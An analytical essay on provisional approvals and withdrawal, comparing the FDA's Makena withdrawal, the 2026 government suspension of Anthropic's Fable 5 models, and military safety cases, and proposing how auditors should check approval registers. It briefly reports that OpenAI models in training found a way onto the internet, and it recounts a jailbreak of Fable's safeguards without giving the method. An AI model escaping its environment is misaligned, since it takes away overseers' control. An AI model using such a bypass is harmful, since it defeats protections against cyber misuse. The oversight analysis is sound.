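Withdrawals were rare for a long time. Only about 36 of the 278 applications (13%) had ended in one, and half of those came after January 2021. The FDA and the companies therefore withdrew about as many approvals in under two years as in the previous 28. The increase came partly because a panel of cancer experts reviewed approvals that had remained open without proof of benefit. After the panel voted against several immunotherapy drugs for certain cancers, their makers withdrew them for those uses, according to BioPharma Dive. The public vote by outside experts seems to have prompted these withdrawals after years of waiting. Companies were probably also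 more willing to give up one use of a drug because they could keep selling it for others.

### How often bad results lead to withdrawal

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed what happened after the FDA gave early approval to 46 uses of cancer drugs between 2013 and 2017. They counted each use of a drug separately, and all 46 had more than five years of follow-up.

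Confirmatory trials showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life in 20 of the 46 cases. They showed neither in 19, and the other seven had no results yet. The FDA converted 29 to regular approval, ten left the market, and seven were still undecided after a median of 6.3 years.

It seems very likely that the ten withdrawn uses were all among the 19 that showed neither benefit. If so, about 53% of those 19 were withdrawn, and the other nine received regular approval. That withdrawal rate is far below the 84% that made early use worthwhile in the invented worked example.

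The comparison is only rough, because a drug can be useful without meeting either of the study's tests. The FDA often accepts evidence that a drug delays the growth of a cancer, and it relied on this for 21 of the 48 conversions examined among approvals from 2013 to 2023. Patients may value that delay even if they don't live longer. In seven other cases the FDA relied mainly on tumour shrinkage, the same kind of evidence that typically justifies an early approval. In one case it converted the approval even though the confirmatory trial was negative.

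Converting an accelerated approval to a regular one also makes later correction harder. Cliff said that the FDA gives up significant leverage when it does this, because it then has more trouble withdrawing the drug or getting companies to finish further trials on time, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). A regulator that converts a doubtful drug's approval to close an old case gives up leverage it would need if the doubts turned out to be right.

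Among the uses approved between 2013 and 2017, the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. Some of that fall must be an artefact, since a drug approved in 2017 could not have been on the market for 9.9 years when the study came out in 2024. But the surge in withdrawals after January 2021 suggests that the FDA and the companies had also become quicker to act.

### The withdrawal of Makena

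Makena was an injection intended to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in February 2011, after a trial in which women who took it were less likely to give birth early. The agency thought fewer early births would probably mean healthier babies, but the trial had not been designed to test that.

The results of a second trial, which was supposed to settle the question, came out in 2019. That was three years later than expected according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, while BioPharma Dive puts the delay at 64 months. The trial enrolled 1,708 women in nine countries. Of those who received Makena, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those who received a placebo, and their babies were no healthier. FDA advisers voted nine to seven that year to recommend withdrawal.

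*Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) records that the FDA's drug centre proposed in October 2020 to withdraw approval of Makena, and that the manufacturer asked for a hearing nine days later. The FDA agreed to one in August 2021. The two sides then spent more than a year on documents, the choice of experts and the wording of questions before the hearing in October 2022.

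By then the manufacturer, Covis, accepted that the second trial had not shown the benefit it was supposed to confirm. But it argued that the women in that trial, most of whom lived outside the United States, were at lower risk than those in the first, so the drug might still help women at high risk. The drug centre checked a series of high-risk groups and found no effect in any of them. The new panel voted 15 to 0 that the second trial did not verify a benefit for babies, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that Makena worked.

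The FDA ordered Makena off the market on 6 April 2023, more than 12 years after approving it and two and a half years after the agency's own experts proposed withdrawal. Fortune (2023) reported that the drug's maker, Covis, had repeatedly tried to keep it on sale while doing more studies, which would in effect have renewed the approval. BioPharma Dive reported that Covis also asked for a delay before the withdrawal took effect, and that the FDA refused.

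Makena was the only approved treatment of its kind, which helps to explain the resistance to withdrawing it. Doctors who stopped using it would have no other drug to offer. But the lack of an alternative doesn't make an ineffective drug useful, and having Makena on the market may have made it less urgent to find a treatment that worked.

The long process had some value, because the drug centre had to answer Covis's objections in public and the result was clearer than the close vote in 2019. But patients kept taking a drug of no proven benefit while the lawyers and experts argued, and the manufacturer made more sales with each month of delay.

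### What patients gained, and the 2022 law

These failures have to be weighed against the lives that early approval extended. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated its effect on people covered by Medicare, which insures Americans aged 65 and over. Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 of them received cancer drugs after accelerated approval but before a final decision. They gained an estimated 76,000 years of life, an average of about five months each.

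The gains were very uneven. Only 45% of the patients took a drug for a use with a proven effect on survival, and they gained about 11 months on average. Three of the 90 approved uses, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the extra years of life. About 30,000 patients, or 17%, received drugs for uses that the FDA or the manufacturers later withdrew. Early access added $20.1 billion to Medicare's spending, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. The cost per year gained was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer.

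The estimates depend on a fairly simple model of survival, but they suggest that many patients would have died sooner without accelerated approval. Finding the ineffective drugs faster would be better than ending the program. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, looked for early signs of which approvals would take longer to resolve. Among 102 cancer uses that eventually received regular approval, those with a confirmatory trial already under way at the time of accelerated approval took a median of 2.8 years to receive it, compared with 5.6 years for the others. The gap was about as large when the researchers included drugs that the FDA or the companies withdrew.

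Doctors could also learn something about a drug from the length of the delay. Drugs that helped patients live longer reached regular approval in a median of 2.2 years, and the rest took 3.7. A company with a successful trial has reason to report it quickly, so people should become more suspicious of a drug as its trial drags on. But they tend to become less suspicious as use continues without incident.

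Congress had already acted on earlier research of this kind. A law it passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before accelerated approval, or to start within a set time afterwards. Companies must report on their progress every six months, according to RAPS. The law also changed the procedure for withdrawing drugs, but it did not apply to cases already in progress, such as Makena's.

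It is too early to say how much the law has helped. Tibau and colleagues studied drugs approved up to 2022, before it could have had much effect. They found that 79% of the trials had begun before approval even without a legal requirement, so the law should matter most for the other fifth. Even with an earlier start, those trials might remain slow for other reasons, such as difficulty finding patients. In January 2025 the inspector general reviewed how the FDA had used accelerated approval for 24 drugs and raised concerns about three of them (HHS OIG, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*).

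An AI lab could easily copy the main idea by not letting staff use a model until the remaining tests had been started, not just planned, and had people and computing power assigned to them.

### Two AI models withdrawn within four days

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Both were offline by the night of 12 June.

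Anthropic had finished its review, so the suspension did not end a provisional approval. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection. The case still shows how quickly a widely available AI model can be withdrawn.

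Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to get Anthropic's Fable model to give information about software weaknesses, which its safeguards were supposed to prevent. Amazon told administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies also contacted the government, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to do so but no details of the threat.

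After Anthropic refused, the Commerce Department sent a letter at 5:21 p.m. that used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that this was the first time the government had used export controls to stop access to an AI model already in public use.

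The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies return to Mythos in late June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in more than 99% of cases the filter blocks the technique Amazon found, but that it also interferes more often with harmless programming work.

### Whether the order was justified

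The government argues that it acted as a last resort. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks described the result as "operability of a cyber weapon". According to the South Korean outlet DigitalToday, the government asked the National Security Agency to look at Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the flaw.

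Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, thought the government's response did not fit the findings. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions people ask when defending a system.

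Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government has not published its own evidence. Officials may have been worried more about what else the same technique might unlock in a model as capable as Mythos than about what Amazon had shown. That would have been a reasonable concern on 12 June, before anyone had time to investigate. Anthropic later concluded that the technique exposed none of Mythos's distinctive abilities, and it says government testers called both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, a brief pause was defensible, but shutting off the models for nearly three weeks looks excessive.

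Officials and other sources told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the government had also acted hastily and crudely, partly because of clashing personalities. Ninety minutes was too short to fix a flaw that the government had not fully described, though Anthropic built a filter within weeks.

Lawyers have doubts about the legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein calls the authority plausible but the facts murky. Export law clearly applies to a model's weights, but ordinary users never receive those. It has not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend it to them. An essay in the Harvard Law Review adds that the letter targeted the models without specifying which of their outputs the law controlled.

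Days before the Commerce Department's June letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, provided that outside experts assessed them and the rules prevented favouritism. He and the administration therefore agreed that someone should be able to withdraw a model, but disagreed about how much evidence that should require.

### What made withdrawal possible

Fable had been available for less than four days, its users had other models to turn to, and the government forced the decision. Any of these could explain why Fable went offline so quickly when the other systems stayed in use for years.

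| | GCC High | Makena | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the decision | Nearly five years | 12 years | Less than four days |
| Substitute | Other suppliers, but moving is slow and expensive | No other approved drug | Older Claude models and competitors' models |
| Power to stop use | FedRAMP could refuse its approval, but agencies had already authorised their own use | The FDA could withdraw the drug after a hearing | The Commerce Department could act the same day |
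| Outcome | Authorised with conditions | Withdrawn | Offline for nearly three weeks, then restored |

Outside force was necessary on 12 June because Anthropic had refused to act voluntarily. It is not always necessary, though. OpenAI withdrew its long-running model from its own staff after finding the faults itself and agreeing that they were serious. Force matters most when the developer sincerely disputes the danger or has too much to lose by admitting it.

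The FDA had the legal power to remove Makena but could not do so quickly, because it had to offer the manufacturer a hearing. The Commerce Department could impose its controls at once, without giving detailed reasons. Procedure probably explains more of the difference in speed than the strength of the evidence does, because the FDA had much better evidence than the Commerce Department.

The order was probably easier to give and obey because Fable had been in use only briefly and Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could go back to what they had used the week before. If Fable had been running for two years inside hospitals and banks, officials would have had to weigh the danger of leaving it on against the danger of turning it off. This was less of a problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which they restricted later that month, before its public launch.

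Even four days had created some dependence. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable when it went offline. French politicians complained that a country relying on foreign AI could lose access overnight. Their anger was partly about relying on American technology in general, but it shows how quickly withdrawing a popular model becomes political.

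It also helped that the withdrawal was temporary. Anthropic promised to restore access as soon as possible, and both sides wanted a quick settlement. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the threat of another shutdown could have hindered the sale. Users tolerate an interruption more easily than a permanent loss, so the episode is weak evidence about whether anyone could permanently retire a popular model over a flaw its developer could not fix.

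A power to withdraw models at once could also give companies a reason to look for fewer flaws or keep them to themselves, since reporting a flaw could lead to a shutdown the next day. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might discourage AI labs from being open with the government about their models.

A better procedure would combine the speed of the Fable order with the fairness of the Makena hearing. A regulator could suspend a model immediately but would have to show the developer its evidence on the first day. The suspension would end after, say, seven days unless an independent panel voted to extend it. Under this rule, Anthropic would still have lost Fable for a week on weak evidence, which would have harmed its customers. If a similar rule had applied to Makena in 2020, women would have stopped taking the drug while the experts argued, instead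 of two and a half years later.

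## Checking whether provisional approvals have become a bypass

Regulators and companies fought over Makena and Fable 5 in public, but outsiders never hear about most provisional approvals. Each also tends to look reasonable by itself, because somebody had a good reason to grant it. An auditor, board member or regulator has to look at all of them together to tell whether they have become a routine bypass.

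### What to ask for

The first thing to request is a register of every provisional approval from the past year, including those that have ended. If the organisation can't produce one within a few days, nobody there knows how many unreviewed systems people are using. For each approval, the register should give:

- the system, its users and the permitted use
- the person who granted the approval, and the owner who must finish the review
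- the date use began, the original expiry date and the current one
- each renewal, with its reason and who granted it
- the tests still unfinished and the conditions nobody has met yet
- any objection from the testers, in their own words
- the outcome, and any change the developers made to the system because of the review

If an official types each new expiry date over the old one, a ten-month-old approval can look like one from last week.

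A register contains only what somebody entered in it, so the auditor should also list the systems in use from the access logs and look each one up in the register. This will find systems whose approval has expired or was never given. The auditor should also check anything that staff relabelled as a pilot or moved to a lower risk category shortly before a deadline. There may be a good reason for the change, but somebody should be able to explain it.

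### Forty approvals in a year

Suppose a large AI lab granted 40 provisional approvals last year, each for a different system. It closed ten with a sign-off by the original expiry date. It renewed 24, and all of those are still open. The other six expired, but people are still using the systems. The lab refused none.

| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed on time | 10 of 40 | 25% |
| Renewed at least once | 24 of 40 | 60% |
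| Expired but still in use | 6 of 40 | 15% |
| In use without a finished review | 30 of 40 | 75% |
| Finished reviews that ended in refusal | 0 of 10 | 0% |

The six expired approvals are the most urgent because people can still use those systems without permission. The lab can deal with them in a day by cutting off access or making a decision on each one. The 24 renewals are harder to interpret. They could come from lenient managers or from a shortage of reviewers, so before blaming anyone, the auditor should compare the number of requests with the number of reviews the lab can finish.

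The average time to complete a review can hide the problem because it leaves out reviews that are still open. If ten closed reviews took an average of 18 days and 30 others have been open for 150 days, a manager can truthfully report an average completion time of 18 days. It is better to ask for the age of the open approvals, starting with the oldest.

The auditor also needs to know how many systems the lab introduced in total. If the lab introduced 400 systems, gave 40 of them provisional approval, and finished reviewing the rest before use, provisional approval was the exception, at 10%. If it introduced only 44, the same 40 approvals make up 91% of the total, so provisional approval was the normal way to proceed.

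### What it means if nobody refuses

Provisional approvals are a routine bypass only if the full review also no longer affects the outcome. The lack of refusals may suggest this but doesn't prove it. If one system in ten deserves refusal and reviewers always recognise it, the chance of 40 reviews without a refusal is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%, so luck would be a poor explanation.

But the lab has not finished 40 reviews. It has finished ten, and the chance of no refusals in ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The other 30 systems show that the lab is slow to reach decisions, which is a serious fault, but they can't show what its reviewers would do if they finished. The result also depends on how common bad systems are and how good the reviewers are at spotting them:

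| Systems that deserve refusal | Reviewers recognise them | No refusals in 10 reviews | No refusals in 40 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Always | 35% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 10 | Half the time | 60% | 13% |
| 1 in 50 | Always | 82% | 45% |

These figures are calculated as if the systems were independent. Models from one lab often share training methods and therefore faults, so long runs of good or bad results are more likely than the table shows.

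The chance that the review works also depends on how confident the auditor was beforehand, so the 1.5% should not be read as that chance. Suppose an auditor is 80% confident at first that the review works, and assumes that a broken review never refuses anything. If one system in ten is bad, 40 finished reviews without a refusal should reduce that confidence to about 6%, but ten should reduce it only to about 58%.

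The absence of refusals can also have innocent explanations. Developers may hold back their weakest systems, or reviewers may find faults that the developers then fix. If the register shows that reviewers forced changes to six of the ten systems they finished reviewing, the review is clearly useful even without a refusal.

A more direct test is to put a system with a planted fault into the queue, much as Anthropic did when it gave its auditors models trained to misbehave. If the reviewers miss the fault, they need better tests, but those won't help if the reviewers find it and a manager renews the approval anyway.

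Managers who know that late reviews count against them have a reason to close unfinished reviews, so the auditor also has to read some of the closed files.

### A safety case that was closed too soon

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry that published *The Nimrod Review* (2009), writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

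The Nimrod had a *safety case*, a document that identifies a system's dangers and argues that they are under control. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes passages from the review saying that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The work ended in March 2005, so a register would have shown a completed review for almost 18 months before the fire.

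The file would have given a different impression, because BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. These shares can't be added together because some hazards were in both groups, including H73, a catastrophic fire around the hot pipe's duct. For many of the open hazards, BAE had written little more than a vague recommendation for "further work".

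Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. In the review's view, this lulled the project team and QinetiQ's representatives into a false sense of security. QinetiQ was the independent adviser, but it was relying on BAE's account of BAE's own work. Those involved also widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Officials make the same weak inference when they renew an approval because the past year was uneventful.

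Haddon-Cave considered the accident avoidable. BAE replied that its cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Even if BAE is right that what started the fire will never be settled, the company had still handed over a safety case with a large share of its hazards unresolved.

Anyone could have discovered this in an afternoon by asking for the hazard list and counting the open entries. The invented lab has only ten closed files, so its auditor can read them all. In an organisation with 100 closed reviews, 30 of them hollow, a random sample of eight has about a 95% chance of including at least one hollow review.

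### A helicopter flying on an interim release

On 2 June 1994 an RAF Chinook helicopter, ZD576, flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland. The crash killed four crew and 25 passengers, who worked in security and intelligence in Northern Ireland. The helicopter was an HC-2, a newly upgraded model with computer-controlled engines. It had reached its detachment in Northern Ireland two days earlier.

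*The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) reports that the military's own test centre could not support the HC-2 helicopter's release in 1993. The testers could not verify the engine-control software and called the risk "unquantifiable". They recommended restrictions to reduce the risk, including extra checks before each flight, a weight limit of 18 tonnes and landing as soon as possible if an engine behaved strangely. On 9 November 1993 the responsible official, Sir Donald Spiers, issued an interim release that made these restrictions mandatory, and the RAF authorised the helicopter for service shortly afterwards. It received full release in September 1998, nearly five years later, after the manufacturer had updated the software.

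A good register would have shown the approval's interim status, restrictions and age. It might also have shown a wider pattern, since Philip and colleagues note that shortages of time and resources often led to an initial, restricted release. But a list of conditions doesn't show whether they resolve the testers' objection. A weight limit helps a crew land if one engine fails, and checks before take-off can expose some faults, but neither verifies the software. The register should therefore include the objection in the testers' own words.

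People who have studied the documents still disagree about what the interim release allowed. Philip and colleagues treat it as permission to fly within the stated limits. The testers suspended their own test flights in June 1994, but Philip and colleagues say this did not invalidate clearances already issued, and the testers resumed in October without asking for further limits. The Chinook Justice Campaign, which represents many of the bereaved families, says "interim" meant that nobody should rely on the release at all. According to West Coast Today's *‘Meet us and listen’*, a court judgment records that the test centre sent a message on the day of the crash saying "in strong terms that the HC2 should not be flown".

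An organisation can prevent much of this argument by writing down which uses an approval permits. It should also require someone to make and sign a new decision whenever testers stop their own work for safety reasons, even if that decision is to carry on.

Nobody has established why ZD576 crashed. An RAF board of inquiry thought the crew had most likely chosen too shallow a climb to clear the hill, and two senior officers then declared both pilots grossly negligent. Philip and colleagues recommended setting that finding aside because the RAF's rules required "absolutely no doubt whatsoever" before anyone blamed dead aircrew. An engineering investigator found no evidence of a malfunction that could have contributed, except possibly in the radar altimeter. But the helicopter had no flight recorder and fire had damaged most of the wreckage, so the investigator couldn't confirm that everything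 was working. We therefore can't tell from the crash whether the interim release was safe or a fatal mistake.

The dispute continued after the 2011 review. Liam Fox, the defence secretary who commissioned it, told Parliament that the review did not support allegations of a cover-up of technical problems, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mull of Kintyre Review* (2011). He added that the Chinook had had an excellent safety record since the crash. In June 2026 Fox said that the ministry might have misled him and the reviewers about the helicopter's airworthiness, according to West Coast Today's *Former Defence Secretary*.

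The families filed a legal claim in September 2025 to force a new investigation. The ministry argued that the claim was too late and that an investigation would serve no "practical purpose", according to Vibe 107.6's *Legal challenge over fatal 1994 RAF Chinook crash thrown out*. In July 2026 a High Court judge agreed that the claim was too late. The judge did not rule on the merits of the families' evidence, and two of the four members of the 2011 review now support a further investigation, according to West Coast Today's *Chinook families vow to fight on*.

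By that summer, 32 years after the crash, officials had recalled about 280 files from the ministry's archive and were examining thousands of paper documents. They might have avoided much of this work if someone had written a few pages in 1993 setting out what each tester and official knew and why the release went ahead.

A 2026 Australian inquiry into the 2023 crash of an army Taipan helicopter, which killed four people, made similar recommendations. It said the army should formally record unacceptable test findings and resolve them before approving equipment, and should make its test organisation independent of the chain of command. Head Topics' *Taipon Helicopter Crash Inquiry Reveals Critical Safety Failures and Fatigue* reports that the army had introduced new software for helmet displays before safety testing was complete and despite test pilots' warnings. As with the Chinook, the inquiry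 couldn't prove that the software caused the crash.

### Who is in a position to check

Internal auditors are best placed to build the register, because they can read the access logs and talk to the testers without negotiating for permission. But management can ignore them, as the US Office of Personnel Management did when its auditors suggested shutting systems down. Many AI developers don't promise to involve internal audit at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave seven of 12 companies a score of zero on this point.

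A board committee has more power over managers but sees less. At OpenAI, the trouble that led to the Hugging Face break-in began about two months before the company disclosed it, when models in training found a way onto the internet, according to Not For Private Gain. If a committee relies on managers to report such problems, managers decide when it hears about them, so internal auditors should send it the register directly. Board members don't have time to read 40 files, but they can ask the owners of the five oldest approvals to explain the delay in person, which would probably get some of the reviews finished.

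Outside assessors often know more about testing models than a board or an ordinary auditor. But they depend on the developer for access and sometimes for their fee, as in the Microsoft case, and they may need its permission to publish. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR rightly states this at the top of its report, but readers still can't know whether OpenAI asked for changes.

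Assessors may also have very little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute got an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in 2025. The testing group SecureBio had eight days with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, and METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A week is enough to run a prepared set of tests, but an assessor who finds something odd on day six can't do much about it before launch.

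A government can demand records that a company would rather keep private, and it doesn't depend on the company's goodwill for its next contract. After the Nimrod inquiry, Britain set up a separate Military Aviation Authority, which began work in April 2010. California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own safety framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a large developer could easily afford the fine. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others, concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI models.

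None of these groups can do the whole job alone. Internal auditors could keep the register, the board could act on it, and outside assessors could read a random sample of closed files. A regulator could then check that all this happened without testing every model itself.

### What outsiders can see of AI developers

The published frameworks give outsiders little to check. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which means that much of the shortfall comes from lacking commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

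Those standards are hard for a young industry to meet, and the scores are partly subjective. The scores also measure what companies promise in writing, and a company may do better or worse than its document. Some frameworks have changed since the study came out in December 2025. The study's finding about wording is therefore more useful than its ranking. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development, so an outsider can't tell whether they have kept their promises.

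Vague wording also hides provisional approvals. A company that promises to test "as appropriate" can let staff start at any time and still claim that its review was complete.

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 give outsiders a much closer look at one company. According to ITPro, OpenAI may give four assessors internal material such as source code, training data and unreleased versions of its models, depending on what each evaluation needs:

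- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It can see records of flagged behaviour and of what staff did about it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish what it finds.

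This is far more than a week with a finished model, and it should help show whether OpenAI's tests and monitors are any good. But none of the announced tasks involves checking whether staff started using a model before its review was complete, or how often managers extended permission to do so. Apollo might come across this in the intervention records. OpenAI could add the question to a later round, since it describes these four assessments as a first phase.

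Assessors can also work without the developer's help. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests that METR ran on DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 with no company involvement. Nobody had to approve the results. But tests of a released model can only show what it does now, not who allowed its early use.

| Question | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|
| When did the public get the model? | The date |
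| Which tests had the developer reported by then? | Usually the system card's account |
| When did staff start using it? | Sometimes the date, as with Mythos Preview |
| Which required tests were unfinished at that point? | Rarely anything, unless the developer admits it later |
| How many approvals did managers renew or let expire? | Nothing |
| How often did a review end in refusal? | Only the cases the developer announces, such as GPT-6.1 Astra |

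Developers could fill in most of the last three rows by publishing a few totals each year: how many systems they introduced, how many began on a provisional approval, and how many of those approvals they closed on time, renewed, refused or left running after expiry. The totals would not reveal how a model works. A company that published poor figures would look worse than a rival that published none, so the law probably has to require the totals and set common definitions. An outsider would also have to check the totals against the access logs, because managers may not have noticed that they let an approval lapse.
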